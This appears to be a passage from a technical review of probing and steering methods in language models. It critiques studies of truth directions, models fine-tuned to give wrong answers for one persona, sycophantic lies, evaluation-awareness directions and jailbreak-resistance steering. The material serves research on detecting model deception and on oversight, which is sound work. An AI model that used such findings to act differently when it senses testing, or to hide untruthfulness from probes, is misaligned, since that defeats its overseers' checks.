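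Sadiekh and colleagues interpret the results as evidence about a model's internal alignment, which goes further than the control supports. A safe statement is usually also truer, kinder and more socially acceptable, and removing "not" removes all of these differences at once. To determine which of these differences the probe tracks, the experiment would need statements that are harmful but true, or safe but false.

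### What a preceding statement should change

The probability computed from a truth direction for a hypothesis should rise after a premise that supports the hypothesis, fall after one that contradicts it, and stay the same after an irrelevant one. For example, the premise that four children are playing in water should raise the probability that the children are wet.

Probability theory also constrains what should happen when the premise is false:

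P(H) = P(Q) P(H | Q) + (1 − P(Q)) P(H | not Q)

P(H) is a weighted average of the other two probabilities, so it must lie between them. If learning that Q is true makes H more likely, learning that Q is false must make H less likely.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tests whether probes behave this way. Its prompts state that a premise is correct or incorrect, then do the same for a hypothesis. In SNLI, both sentences describe a picture the model can't see. In EntailmentBank, the premises are scientific facts and the hypothesis is an answer to a school science question. Other prompts replace the premise with random characters or an unrelated sentence, or leave it out.

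The table gives average probabilities in Llama-2-7b for hypotheses that follow from the premise. The last two columns give the size of the shift from an irrelevant premise divided by the shift from the real one, so 1 means both premises moved the probe equally far.

| Dataset and probe | No premise | Premise "correct" | Premise "incorrect" | Random characters | Unrelated premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
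| EntailmentBank, logistic regression, trained without premises | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| EntailmentBank, logistic regression, trained with premises | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| EntailmentBank, difference of means, trained with premises | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| SNLI, logistic regression, trained without premises | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| SNLI, logistic regression, trained with premises | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
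| SNLI, difference of means, trained with premises | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

All these probes responded to a relevant premise in the right direction, including those trained without premises. No layer had a probe that was both better than chance and insensitive to the premise. But irrelevant text also shifted the probes' outputs, often as much as a relevant premise did. Part of this may be noise, because the score counts shifts in either direction, so random ones can't cancel out. Training with premises reduced the effect of irrelevant text but didn't eliminate it.

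The probes do worst on SNLI when the premise, a description of a picture, is called incorrect. This should make the hypothesis less likely than it was with no premise, but the probability rises from about 0.5 to about 0.8, which is impossible for coherent probabilities. The probes seem to respond to the content of the premise but are largely unaffected by the word "incorrect", much like probes that are unaffected by "not".

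Schouten and colleagues consider another explanation, that a model might ignore what the prompt asserts and rely on its own estimate of whether the premise is true. The probes should then rate the hypothesis as equally likely whether the prompt calls the premise correct or incorrect. They came closer to this pattern on SNLI than on EntailmentBank. This is the reverse of what one would expect, because a model may have learned the scientific facts in EntailmentBank but can't see the pictures that SNLI's premises describe. In OLMo-7B, instruction tuning made the later layers more sensitive to whether the prompt affirmed or denied the premise, which suggests that tuned models are more likely to accept earlier assertions.

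Schouten and colleagues tested whether Llama-2-13b uses the direction to draw inferences by shifting the activations of premises from true towards false. The probability of hypotheses that followed from the premises fell by at most about ten percentage points, and the probability of contradicted hypotheses rose. Directions from the difference of means and from a variant of CCS had larger effects than the one from logistic regression. This is good evidence, stronger than probe accuracy alone, that the directions play some part in how the model combines statements. However, they used the same direction to shift the activations and to measure the effect.

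*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect truth directions to be sensitive to context. In ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a model can predict later words better if it tracks whether the text so far has been true. A one-layer transformer trained on data with this pattern first memorised facts and then learned to separate true from false along a linear direction. If large models learn truth directions in the same way, these directions may partly represent how reliable a text is, and an earlier falsehood could then affect how the model represents later statements, even unrelated ones.

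### Instructions, harder questions and other kinds of truth

Adding a question that gives no information about the statement can change the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements and on the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two directions were almost at right angles, and in some layers the probes trained on plain statements transferred poorly to the prompts with the question. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions, so asking for a judgement changed the direction more than rewording the question did.

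Instructions also helped some probes generalize. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with one operation averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts without instructions and reached 1.0 with them.

Instructions did not help with harder questions. A probe trained on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. In arithmetic, a probe trained on statements with two operations scored below 0.65 on statements with three. The longer statements also differ in length and form, so difficulty may not be the only cause. Still, this seriously limits the prospect of training a probe on easy questions and using it where people don't know the answer.

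*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical), along with lies told to please the user and lies told when the prompt calls for them. Probes trained on one kind often transferred poorly to another, but a probe trained on all of them did well. So a general direction exists, but training on a single kind of truth may not find it, just as training on positive statements alone finds a mixture of t_G and t_P. The more specific directions steered the models better than the general one.

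Unsupervised methods can't easily use varied training data to solve this problem. A supervised probe is trained to match labels, so varied examples help it find what those with the same label have in common. Without labels, more variety also adds more differences that a probe might find instead of truth.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, to make "quirky" models that err when the prompt mentions Bob and answer correctly when it mentions Alice. They fine-tuned each model separately on 12 datasets, which gave 96 quirky models. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

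Only Bob's prompts show whether a probe trained on Alice's has learned to track the correct answer or the model's output. In the hardest test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones.

Mallen and colleagues report how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance a probe recovers:

recovered share = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

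The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained with Bob's labels on Bob's prompts. For hard questions, the ceiling was 0.87 and the floor was 0.53, so recovering 75% of the gap between them corresponds to an AUROC of 0.79.

| Method | Contrast pairs | Labels | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy to Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
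| Logistic regression | No | Yes | 81% | 68% |
| Difference of means | No | Yes | 76% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | Yes | Yes | 89% | 75% |
| Difference of means | Yes | Yes | 85% | 72% |
| CCS | Yes | For the sign only | 66% | 54% |
| CRC-TPC | Yes | For the sign only | 66% | 54% |

Contrast pairs helped the supervised probes by 3 to 9 points. Labels made a larger difference, since with contrast pairs, logistic regression recovered 21 to 23 points more than CCS. All the methods did much better than the floor.

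One advantage of CCS and CRC-TPC is that they rarely switched to Bob's answers, and that their performance on Alice's questions was a good guide to their performance on Bob's. Supervised probes were less predictable, especially in later layers, where they sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on the kind of data it was trained on as it did at its best layer.

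Burns pointed out that an unsupervised method can also train on the questions of interest. But when Mallen and colleagues trained CCS and CRC-TPC on all the data, including Bob's prompts and the hard questions, the recovered share fell from 54% to 15% for CCS and to 36% for CRC-TPC. They conclude that these methods do not benefit directly from being unsupervised. One possible reason is that Bob's prompts add another feature, whether Bob would give that answer, which also has opposite values in the two halves of a pair.

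The unsupervised methods also did much worse when the wording varied. In the table, Mistral 7B was given either a single template, a random mixture of at least ten templates, or varied text that always ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct. The figures measure transfer from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones.

| Method | Single template | Mixture | Varied text, same final question |
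|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 63% | 70% | 57% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 87% | 83% | 65% |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 87% | 71% | 78% |
| CCS | 67% | −1% | 52% |
| CRC-TPC | 59% | 6% | 64% |

With mixed templates, CCS and CRC-TPC recovered almost nothing, while supervised probes on the same contrast pairs still recovered 71–83%. The activations must therefore have contained the answer, but the unsupervised methods did not find it. Asking the same final question every time restored most of their performance, perhaps because truth was again the main difference within the pairs.

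Mallen and colleagues advise caution about their contrast-pair results. They recorded the contrast-pair activations at the answer, but they had fine-tuned the models to produce an answer after the prompt, not to process one already there. The results therefore depend on how the fine-tuning carries over to a position it didn't cover. They consider this both a flaw in their experiment and a limit on where contrast-pair methods apply. The table's comparison of probes with and without contrast pairs is also imperfect, because the two kinds use activations from different tokens.

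The quirky models may also be easier to probe than a model that has learned to mislead people during ordinary training. Mallen and colleagues changed the models only slightly, and their training included correct answers in every task, so a representation of the truth remained useful. Mallen and colleagues also assume that a model is truthful on the questions people can check. But a model might use a process that doesn't track truth and happens to give the right answer whenever someone can verify it. A probe trained on those questions could then learn the wrong process while making no errors in training.

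## Directions for other concepts from differences of means

Researchers also use the difference of means to detect or steer character traits, emotions, refusal and other concepts. They usually write the prompts themselves, for example one asking for a polite reply and one asking for a blunt reply, so they know which prompt in each pair is which.

The difference of means avoids the undetermined sign of CCS, but it keeps the consistent differences that mean-centring would remove. A random word like "Banana" has little effect because it averages out over many prompts, but a consistent difference in length, format or tone becomes part of the direction.

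### What enters the average

Suppose each activation is a sum of features, φ(x) = Σ f_i(x) u_i, where u_i is the direction of feature i. The difference of means is then

δ = Σ g_i u_i

where g_i is the average of f_i over the positive prompts minus its average over the negative ones. If no u_i is a combination of the others, δ points along the intended concept only if every other g_i is zero.

For example, suppose the first number in an activation is politeness (1 or −1) and the second is the length of the text in units of 20 words. If the polite prompts have 60 words and the blunt ones have 20, their activations are (1, 3) and (−1, 1). The difference δ is then (2, 2), which is 45 degrees from the politeness direction, (1, 0).

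| Text | Activation | Score along δ | Score along politeness, (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, 60 words | (1, 3) | 8 | 2 |
| Blunt, 20 words | (−1, 1) | 0 | −2 |
| Polite, 20 words | (1, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| Blunt, 60 words | (−1, 3) | 4 | −2 |

The direction separates the training prompts perfectly and would do the same for new prompts from the same source. But it doesn't separate short polite texts from long blunt ones, and steering with it makes the model's replies longer as well as politer. More prompts of the same kind only give a more precise estimate of the same direction, (2, 2). Matching the average lengths of the two sets fixes the problem, even if individual prompts still vary in length.

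### Building matched pairs automatically

Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, note that the two prompt sets often differ in length, syntax and answer format, among other things. Their alternative uses lists of clues, as in a word-guessing game. To steer a model from "treasury" to "bank", the positive prompt might list money, finance, teller and account, while the negative prompt might list money, finance, bonds and reserve. The shared clues keep both lists on the same subject.

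GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words, and four filters reduce them to about 130:

- The first rejects lists that give the answer away, use very generic words, or differ in length by more than two tokens.
- GPT-4o then checks that the clues fit the words and that the lists are balanced.
- A linear probe has to distinguish positive from negative lists with an AUROC of at least 0.70.
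- The last filter merges near-duplicates.

The third filter doesn't guard against artefacts, since a difference in format would also make the lists easy to separate.

Wang and colleagues also built directions for refusal and honesty in this way. They compared these directions with contrastive activation addition, an established method whose pairs here came from multiple-choice questions. A language model scored Llama-3.1-8B's replies from 0 to 2 for how clearly they showed each behaviour.

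| Behaviour and method | Prompts that call for it | Prompts that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, no steering | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Refusal, multiple-choice pairs | 1.36 | 0.58 |
| Refusal, clue lists | 1.66 | 0.28 |
| Honesty, no steering | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Honesty, multiple-choice pairs | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Honesty, clue lists | 1.54 | 0.30 |

The clue-list directions had a stronger effect where it was wanted and a weaker one elsewhere, as expected from a cleaner contrast. But the methods differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the filters contributed. For example, each clue-list direction is an average over three contrasts, such as refusing versus complying, refusing versus explaining, and refusing versus role-playing.

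A concept's direction also depends on the opposite chosen for it. Wang and colleagues plotted directions to three target words, and those to the same target from different starting words had cosine similarities of only about 0.3–0.4. If all the words were represented by vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, the shared target alone would give a similarity of 0.5. Averaging the directions from five starting words improved steering, and the average also worked to some extent on related words that were not included in it.

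### Paired stories for 1,036 concepts

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, treat a concept and its opposite as a single unit, for example by contrasting calm with anxious. They build on Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who found directions for emotions by comparing stories about each emotion with the average over all the others. Scherbakov and colleagues argue that a direction for calm built that way mostly reflects the general contrast between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. The direction also changes when the list of emotions does.

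A person described each pair of concepts in a sentence or two. A language model then invented a setting and wrote two stories from it, one for each concept, with the same characters and similar events. Two models wrote the stories in five languages and ten genres, such as diaries and news reports. This produced 1,000 stories per concept for each of 1,036 pairs, about two million in all, for roughly $500. The researchers averaged activations over each story, leaving out the first 50 tokens, and subtracted one concept's mean from the other's.

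A direction could separate new stories well even when it varied considerably between samples. With eight stories per side, the median AUROC on new stories was 0.81–0.93, depending on the model, but two directions from separate samples had a cosine similarity of only 0.39–0.47. With 500 stories per side, the similarity was above 0.99.

That agreement rules out random error but not artefacts, because both samples came from the same generators. Directions built from different generators' stories, again with 500 per side, had a lower similarity, about 0.87. Each still classified the other generator's stories almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.993). If each direction consists of a shared part and a generator-specific part at right angles to it, and the two specific parts are equally long, a similarity of 0.87 means that each specific part is about 39% as long as the shared part. The shared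 part could also contain artefacts that both generators produce.

Scherbakov and colleagues looked for such artefacts in the text. For the median pair, no story contained the name of its concept. Story length was only weakly related to how quickly a direction settled (rank correlation 0.13–0.19), but this doesn't measure how much length contributes to the direction. Vocabulary was more strongly related, with directions settling more slowly when the two sides used similar words. Truthfulness versus lying was among the slowest 5% in all three models. A difference in vocabulary may be part of a concept, as with violence and safety, but a lie can use the same words as a true statement.

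They also searched 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 passages of web text for the highest-scoring examples of each concept. A language model confirmed at least 16 examples in one of the two collections for 1,025 to 1,030 of the 1,036 pairs. The directions therefore work outside the stories, at least for the texts with the most extreme scores. The search doesn't show whether a direction also responds to correlated concepts. Scherbakov and colleagues concede that a high score may come from a nearby direction.

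### What else changes when a direction is added

Artefacts in the prompts should show up as side effects of steering. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured these side effects for 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They built a direction for each behaviour from prompts that express it and prompts that suppress it. A direction counted as valid only if steering with it significantly changed its behaviour in the intended way in at least one of six types of prompt, and in the opposite way in none. Between 47 and 52 directions passed in each model.

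Even the valid directions had many side effects. Steering had a significant effect in 33% to 50% of the tested combinations of steered and measured behaviour, and the median effect was 0.20–0.25 points on a scale that mostly ran from 1 to 4. In a small control experiment, random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in these effects. At one end, models took more initiative and explained more, and at the other they gave terse answers. If the prompts written to express a behaviour were usually also more elaborate, they would have the same flaw as those in the length example and would produce this pattern. But being thorough requires elaboration, so the pattern doesn't prove that there is an artefact. Response length accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects, so the pattern involves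 more than longer answers.

Cosine similarity between two directions explained at most 23% of the variance in these effects, even in its best variant. Because it is symmetric, it can't capture cases where steering towards one concept increases a second, but steering towards the second reduces the first. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness increased the disclosure of uncertainty, but steering towards disclosure reduced thoroughness. The two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of the pairs with significant effects both ways.

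Ong and colleagues predicted steering effects better by using the difference of means for the behaviour they steered and a trained probe for the behaviour they measured. This fits the distinction between translating and separating directions. They also estimated how later layers transform the added direction. Among the tenth of effects predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign.

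### A direction from 16 pairs

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested whether a direction from a few matched pairs works on very different data. The concept was whether the model is being tested or talking to an ordinary user. Each of the 16 pairs contained the same task twice, introduced once with "You are talking to a real user:" and once with "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The test data were 100 real user prompts and 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, none of which appeared in the pairs.

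In all six models, the direction at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7, while random directions stayed near 0.5. The average for random directions must be close to 0.5, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A. Their spread is more informative. Heidari and colleagues report that it was small, so a random direction in these activations would be unlikely to score as well.

It is less clear that the direction represents being tested. The benchmark prompts also differ from the user prompts in topic, style and length, so a direction for any of these could separate them. Heidari and colleagues reply that the 16 pairs match in these respects, which makes such features unlikely to dominate the direction. But the model may also associate evaluators and ordinary users with different writing styles, and could represent that difference too.

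The results at other layers add to the doubt. In several layers the AUROC was below 0.5, so the direction ranked the prompts in the wrong order. In Nemotron, the largest model, the direction worked only in the earliest layers. When Heidari and colleagues averaged over all the tokens, Nemotron's middle layers separated the two kinds of prompt, but with the opposite sign from the one they had calibrated on two other benchmarks. A direction that represents being tested should have the same sign on every benchmark. A cleaner test would compare the same prompts with and without signs of an evaluation.

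Steering towards the evaluation side made models mention being tested more often. The average score for such remarks, on a scale from 0 to 3, started near zero and rose by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B but only 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Across individual prompts, however, the direction predicted these remarks about as poorly as random directions did. The pairs contained the word "evaluator", so adding the direction may simply make related words more likely.

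Heidari and colleagues used random directions as a control for classification and correlation but not for steering, even though adding a large random vector can also change a model's behaviour. Scherbakov and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. Their directions reduced a score for harmful compliance from 0.527 to 0.079. Random directions reduced it to 0.377, a third of that reduction. In Llama-3.1-8B, random directions had only about 6% of the effect of their directions.

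### What successful steering proves

A direction might pass these controls and reliably make a model more polite. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that this still wouldn't show that the direction represents politeness, because infinitely many other vectors would have the same effect.

Their theorem concerns small pushes. Let o(h) be the model's logits, the scores it gives to each possible next token, when the activation at some layer is h. Adding a vector v with strength α changes them approximately as follows:

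o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how each logit responds to each number in the activation. If some vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + βv₀) = Jv + βJv₀ = Jv

for any number β. All the vectors v + βv₀ therefore have the same effect as v. For example, if later layers use only the first two of three numbers, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have identical effects, though they are 79 degrees apart.

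The theorem requires a vector v₀ that has no effect, but its stated assumptions don't guarantee one. They require only that J is well defined, the prompts are varied and some push changes the output. A vector with no effect exists only if the rank of J, the number of independent directions that affect the logits, is less than d, the number of dimensions. Language models have many more possible tokens than dimensions, so the rank can equal d, and then no other vector has exactly the same effect as v. For the equivalence to hold on every prompt, the same v₀ must have no effect on any of them.

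Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that the rank can be as high as d, but argue that in practice it is effectively much lower. Their evidence is that activations from 200 prompts vary noticeably along only 57–63 of Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions, and 116–139 of Qwen2.5-3B's 2,048. They say they haven't verified that the dimensions along which activations vary are the ones later layers respond to. The sample is also too small. With one activation per prompt, 200 activations can vary along at most 199 dimensions, so at least 95% of Llama's dimensions would look unused whatever the model did with them. Even if a direction has only a weak effect, a large enough push along it would change the output.

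### The experiments on five traits

The main experiment covered formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in both models. For each trait, Venkatesh and Kurapath computed v from 50 contrast pairs, then compared steering with v to steering with v + v⊥, where v⊥ is a random vector perpendicular to v. Classifiers scored the replies, and the average difference was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Effects below 0.2 are conventionally considered negligible.

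This is a weak test of the claim because v + v⊥ still contains all of v. If v were the only direction that affected politeness, adding a random vector at right angles to it would make no difference either. Showing that a different vector has the same effect would require steering without v.

The pairs may also differ in more than the intended concept. For example, one formality pair contrasts drafting a professional email about quarterly performance with texting a friend about how the quarter went. These differ in format and audience as well as formality, so v could contain all three.

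A second experiment compares v with a different vector, the first principal component of the activations. Their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the resulting scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. This would be good evidence for the claim if both vectors steered strongly, but the scores would also be similar if neither had much effect. To tell which is the case, one needs to compare each vector with no steering.

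Sentiment in Llama, the most striking case, makes the second explanation more plausible. The similarity there was −0.54, so the principal component points partly opposite to v. In the linear approximation, a principal component of the same length as v would have the same effect only if the part of it not along v shifted sentiment 1.54 times as strongly as v does.

Other results conflict with the claim that the vectors are equivalent. When Venkatesh and Kurapath tested v + v⊥ on several types of prompt, it differed from v by up to about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to the classifiers' higher variance on these traits. But the measure divides by the standard deviation, so higher variance alone should make the measured difference smaller.

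They also measured distances between logits directly, this time with v⊥ the same length as v. The table gives four of the ten cases. Its last column, which is not from the paper, is the square root of the sum of the squares of the first two distances. This is the distance to expect if v⊥ acts like any other random vector and the effects of v and a random vector are at right angles.

| Model and trait | No steering to v | v to v + v⊥ | v to a random vector | Expected for a random vector |
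|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 | 59.9 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 165.9 | 163.6 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 | 135.4 |
| Llama, agreeableness | 120.0 | 85.0 | 128.0 | 147.0 |

The second distance would be zero if v⊥ had no effect on the output, but adding v⊥ moved the logits 85–105% as far as v did in Qwen and 54–84% as far in Llama. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this distance is less than the distance from v to a random vector. That comparison makes the effect of v⊥ look small, because replacing v with a random vector also removes the effect of v. The last column is within about 7% of the measured distance in nine of the ten cases, so v⊥ seems to behave much like any random vector.

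### Why the conclusion survives

The warning about interpretation holds even though the experiments don't establish that different vectors produce the same output, because a trait score is a single number. When v is small, steering with it changes the average score in proportion to g · v, where g is the direction that raises the score fastest. Vectors with the same value of g · v therefore have the same effect on the score. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, v can vary along 4,095 of them without changing that effect, even if J has full rank.

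In the length example, (2, 0) and (2, 2) steer equally well if a judge scores only politeness, but a judge who also measured length would tell them apart. Broad measurements like those of Ong and colleagues therefore show much more about what a vector does than a single score can. There are examples in real models too. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, a direction computed from likely and unlikely text changed the models' truth judgments even though it classified truth poorly.

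The theorem also doesn't undermine the difference of means as an estimate. Researchers compute δ from activations, not from the effects of steering, so a given set of prompts determines it exactly. Whether that vector represents the concept depends on how well the prompts match.

### Conditions that do identify a concept

The underlying concepts can be recoverable from activations, given enough structure. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each activation is a linear mixture of hidden concepts. It also assumes that the concepts at each token depend linearly on one another and on those at earlier tokens, plus independent noise. Without further conditions, many different sets of concepts could explain the same activations equally well.

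The theorem adds three conditions. The probability distribution of the concepts must be smooth and positive everywhere, and earlier concepts must influence later ones in sufficiently varied ways. The connections between concepts must be sparse enough that no concept is linked both to another concept and to all of that concept's other neighbours. Under these conditions, among the models that fit the activations, the one with the fewest connections recovers the true concepts, except for their order and scale.

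Someone still has to work out which recovered direction is honesty. The conditions are also hard to check in a real language model. The method assumes that a linear map can recover the concepts from the activations, which is impossible in general if the model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. The theorem also doesn't cover contrast pairs, because it relies on how concepts change along a text rather than on a chosen difference between two prompts.

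For contrast pairs, the formula for δ gives a simpler condition. If features add linearly, the difference of means identifies the concept's direction when every other feature has the same average on both sides. Nobody can check every feature, but averaging over varied sets of pairs can reduce the error. Suppose the polite prompts are longer in one set and more formal in another. With politeness, length and formality as coordinates, the differences of means might be (2, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 2). Each is 45 degrees from politeness, but their average, (2, 1, 1), is 35 degrees away. With ten sets that each have a different artefact of this size, the angle falls to about 18 degrees.

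These two directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, which would alert the experimenter to a problem even if they didn't know what the artefacts were. But if the polite prompts are longer in every set, the directions can agree perfectly even though they all include a length component.
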